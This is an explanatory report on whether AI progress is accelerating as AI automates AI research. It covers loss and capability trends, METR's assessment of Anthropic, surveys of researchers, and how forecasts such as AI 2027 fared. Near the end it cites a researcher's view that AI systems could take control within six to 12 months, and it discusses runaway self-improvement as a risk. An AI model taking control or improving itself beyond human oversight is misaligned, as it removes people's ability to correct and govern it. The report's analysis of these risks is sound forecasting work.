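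Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as one would expect if OpenAI had more catching up to do. The companies used different test data, so the sizes of the two declines can't be compared directly.

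### Why loss and capability disagree

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change of trend at the time of the apparent speedup in OpenAI's base models. If those models had suddenly begun improving several times as fast, one might expect capability scores to have jumped too.

The opposite had happened earlier, when capability rose with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage, and his article reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores while hardly changing the loss.

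In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation for the disagreement. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, because the indexes let models produce as much output as is useful. OpenAI's models may have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

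Suppose an index rises by ten points a year. At first, nine points come from better use of long reasoning and one from better prediction. Later, three come from reasoning and seven from prediction. The contribution from prediction has grown sevenfold, but the index still rises by ten points a year.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 well. If it is right, the break in OpenAI's loss reflects a change in the source of the company's progress, and is little evidence of whether overall progress accelerated. Neither loss nor a general capability index measures how much research a better model gets done.

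### A step, a faster pace or continuing acceleration

Anthropic's index scores could have risen for a year in three ways. A new and larger kind of model might have caused a single jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. Progress might have moved to a faster pace and stayed there. Or it might still be speeding up.

Each doubling of compute or efficiency adds about the same number of index points, so a straight line represents exponential growth and a steeper one represents faster exponential growth. Only a line that keeps bending upwards would suggest a growth exponent above 1 in the growth models.

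The current trend in AECI is about 29 points a year, according to the forum user dprkay in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which implies an earlier pace of about 15. All three patterns could produce a 29-point gain in the first year:

| Pattern | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 14 points, then 15 a year | 21.5 | 29 | 44 |
| Steady 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
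| Pace rises evenly from 15 to 43 a year in the first year, and keeps rising | 11 | 29 | 86 |

Steady and accelerating progress would produce scores that differ by only a few points after six months, but by 28 points after two years. Real scores are also noisy, and new ones are available only when a company finishes a model. One year of data was therefore unlikely to distinguish a faster but steady pace from continuing acceleration.

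The data provide a better test of whether progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos could explain the trend in Anthropic's public models. But the unreleased models in METR's assessment kept improving quickly after Mythos, which doesn't fit a return to the old pace. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well, so some of the 1.9-fold estimate may come from a one-time jump.

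Even a lasting change of pace might have little to do with AI doing research. Commenting on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Few people credited coding agents with that change, because the agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Progress in the industry's best models has not sped up twice.

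This explanation is the most serious alternative to METR's view that AI is the main cause. It explains why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes other companies' models. It explains Anthropic's loss less well, because the loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 and reinforcement learning should hardly affect it. That evidence is weak, though. METR's judgment deserves some weight because it saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but most of the evidence that persuaded METR is redacted, so outsiders can't yet decide between the two explanations.

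Even several years of data can leave the shape of a trend unclear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was one line for older models and, after a jump, a line two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

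The fourth measure, scores on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change might have been too small to detect. The other three measures mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

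The next year of scores should be more informative than the last. Another rise of about 29 points in Anthropic's index would suggest that progress has settled at a faster pace rather than jumped once. A rise of 50 or more would be strong evidence that progress is still accelerating, provided that the benchmarks aren't too saturated to measure it. Publishing the time between successive models, and the compute used for each, would help show whether AI research was responsible for the rise.

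## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most of the evidence that persuaded METR that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is secret, so this section looks at what people close to the work believe. Their opinions show which steps of the argument experts dispute, but not whether the improvement loop will run away. The record of earlier forecasts helps in judging new ones.

### Interviews with AI researchers

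For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 participants mentioned compute as a possible limit. These results are compatible because AI could improve itself recursively without causing runaway progress.

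The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But in steady exponential growth the percentage growth rate stays constant, so participants who accepted this definition may have had quite different growth rates in mind.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The shadow evaluations a year later fit the view of these two better.

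Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. The company researchers discussed the subject regularly at work and said they had watched earlier objections fail. One academic said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants replied that companies have investors to impress, and several people pointed out that academics who believe in automated research tend to leave for the companies. So company researchers have better information than academics, but they are self-selected and have a reason to be optimistic.

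The way participants were selected affects all of the study's results. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal recommendations, and only 14% agreed to take part. If only half of those invited saw automated research as a top risk, but 22% of that half accepted and 5.5% of the others did, the study would still have found that 20 of its 25 participants held that view. The study is therefore more useful for its explanations of why people disagree than for its counts of how many hold each view.

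Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half thought companies would keep research-capable AI for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The first expectation has partly come true, because Anthropic has since limited what its public model Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research.

### Surveys and the wording of questions

In a much larger survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant got one of three related questions about an intelligence explosion, according to AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey. One question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, progress will accelerate, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technology advance far faster. Participants who got this question estimated how likely the argument was to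 be about right.

That question is conditional, so someone could think the argument is correct and still expect it to take a century before AI does nearly all research. The question also concerns technology in general, so someone who expected runaway progress in software but slow progress in factories and medicine might answer no.

Forecasts in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). For AI that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The second date was also 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Researchers evidently don't have stable views on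 such distant events.

### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about something more specific. They surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. The main question used *effective compute*, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice the computation and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

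Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

Both groups then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this assumption removed most of the disagreement. They would have learned little from AI succeeding at day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. The shadow evaluations suggest that the AI systems available to outsiders in mid-2026 were still far from able to handle month-long projects.

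The groups disagreed much more about consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the AI forecasters' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so people who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree widely about its effects.

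With only 18 participants, a few changed answers could shift the medians substantially. The question also does not specify the cause of the acceleration, so acceleration from a surge in spending or a new training method would count even if people still did all the research.

### AI 2027 against events

The best-known detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes a fictional company that automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. Because the scenario gives specific numbers, it is easier to check than most forecasts.

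Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Both worked on the scenario, so they were grading their own forecast. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
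| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese companies' distance behind the leader | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its main AI projects by mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August |

The scenario's forecasts have been good on the broad course of events, especially the rise of coding agents, and weaker on politics. But its most important claims are about 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

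Forecasters at the AI Futures Project became more cautious during 2025, but the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

A simple version of the August forecast uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI was doubling programmers' speed, an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, and the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. If each doubling took three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, the date would be November 2027. Changing only the growth rate therefore moves the forecast by half a year.

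Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to imply that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. AI 2027 also had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but that figure covers only software research and can't be compared directly with the 1.7. On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms must improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

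In August, the project had judged AI's effect on research to be well behind the scenario. Three months later it judged the effect to be ahead, mostly because it had replaced its earlier estimate with a better-informed one. All the forecasters on the project now think an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

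### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with several groups' predictions. He concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

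Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. The best score had reached 94% by September.

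Forecasters made smaller errors about revenue and the wider economy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

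This record is useful but not neutral, because Todd chose which predictions to compare and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Several wrong forecasts on related tests are also closer to one large error than to several separate ones, because whatever made models better at mathematics probably made them better at programming too.

Forecasts of research speed are more relevant to the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb relates labour to research speed, had expected research to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, and that AI alone would make it 1.7 times as fast. By these figures, the extra speed from AI was between two and five times what Greenblatt expected.

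Greenblatt may still be nearly right. METR's plausible range reaches down to 1.3, and its estimate for all developers is only 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

The AI Futures Project's missed forecast raises a similar problem. Less than three months before its November update, even its most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. A measurement that surprising is a reason to check the measurement as well as to doubt the model. Suppose METR would be ten times as likely to report such a figure if the speed-up were real than if it were not. A 4% chance would then rise to about 29%. Lifland and colleagues changed their view much more than this, which makes sense only if they had already lost confidence in the model behind the 4%.

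### Money and shared information

Company leaders now make very strong claims. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The article uses "singularity" to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which requires much less than runaway progress. It also describes investment that depends on such beliefs, including the hundreds of millions of dollars that one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised to build self-improving AI.

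AI companies have a commercial interest in their predictions, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence, but that interest is a poor reason to assume the opposite. By Todd's account, company leaders' forecasts came closest to what happened. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which was closer to METR's later figure than Greenblatt's forecast was. The companies' boldest prediction, Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives it a probability of about 6%.

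Many recent forecasts share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists people who revised their expectations after METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months. Patel, who had doubted that AI without human-like learning could set off an intelligence explosion, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

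These forecasters have different views about AI, so it is informative that the assessment moved them in the same direction. But if METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, they are all likely to be wrong, and so are the AI Futures Project's several methods. Most of those methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Some extrapolate Anthropic's staff surveys or its record of automated tasks, and another keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

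### Why low forecasts don't imply a runaway loop

People can underestimate progress badly even when it never accelerates. Suppose an AI solves 2% of the problems on a test, and its odds of solving a problem double every three months. After six months it solves 7.5%. Someone who extends that gain in a straight line expects 24% after two years, but the actual score is 84%. The forecast is 60 points too low, even though the odds grew at a constant rate. Todd made a version of this mistake when he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

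Forecasters also underestimate progress when it shifts to a faster but steady pace. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted progress about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so progress exceeded his forecasts without accelerating further.

AI doing research may also have contributed little to the gains that surprised people, since larger training runs and reinforcement learning could explain much of the rise in mathematics scores.

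Experts' forecasting record weakens the common argument that an explosion must be far away because most experts think so. Researchers whose forecast for a famous mathematics problem was off by 28 years may be just as wrong about automated research. But that possibility makes a wide range of outcomes more plausible, including a long period of fast, steady progress. The wrong forecasts about research speed are more direct evidence for a feedback loop of AI improving AI, though they concern one company over about a year.

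Forecasters could test the argument better by predicting the quantities its two sides disagree about, such as the yearly gain in Anthropic's capability index and the research effort each further gain requires. If forecasts that assumed a steady pace kept underestimating progress on these measures, that would be evidence for acceleration.
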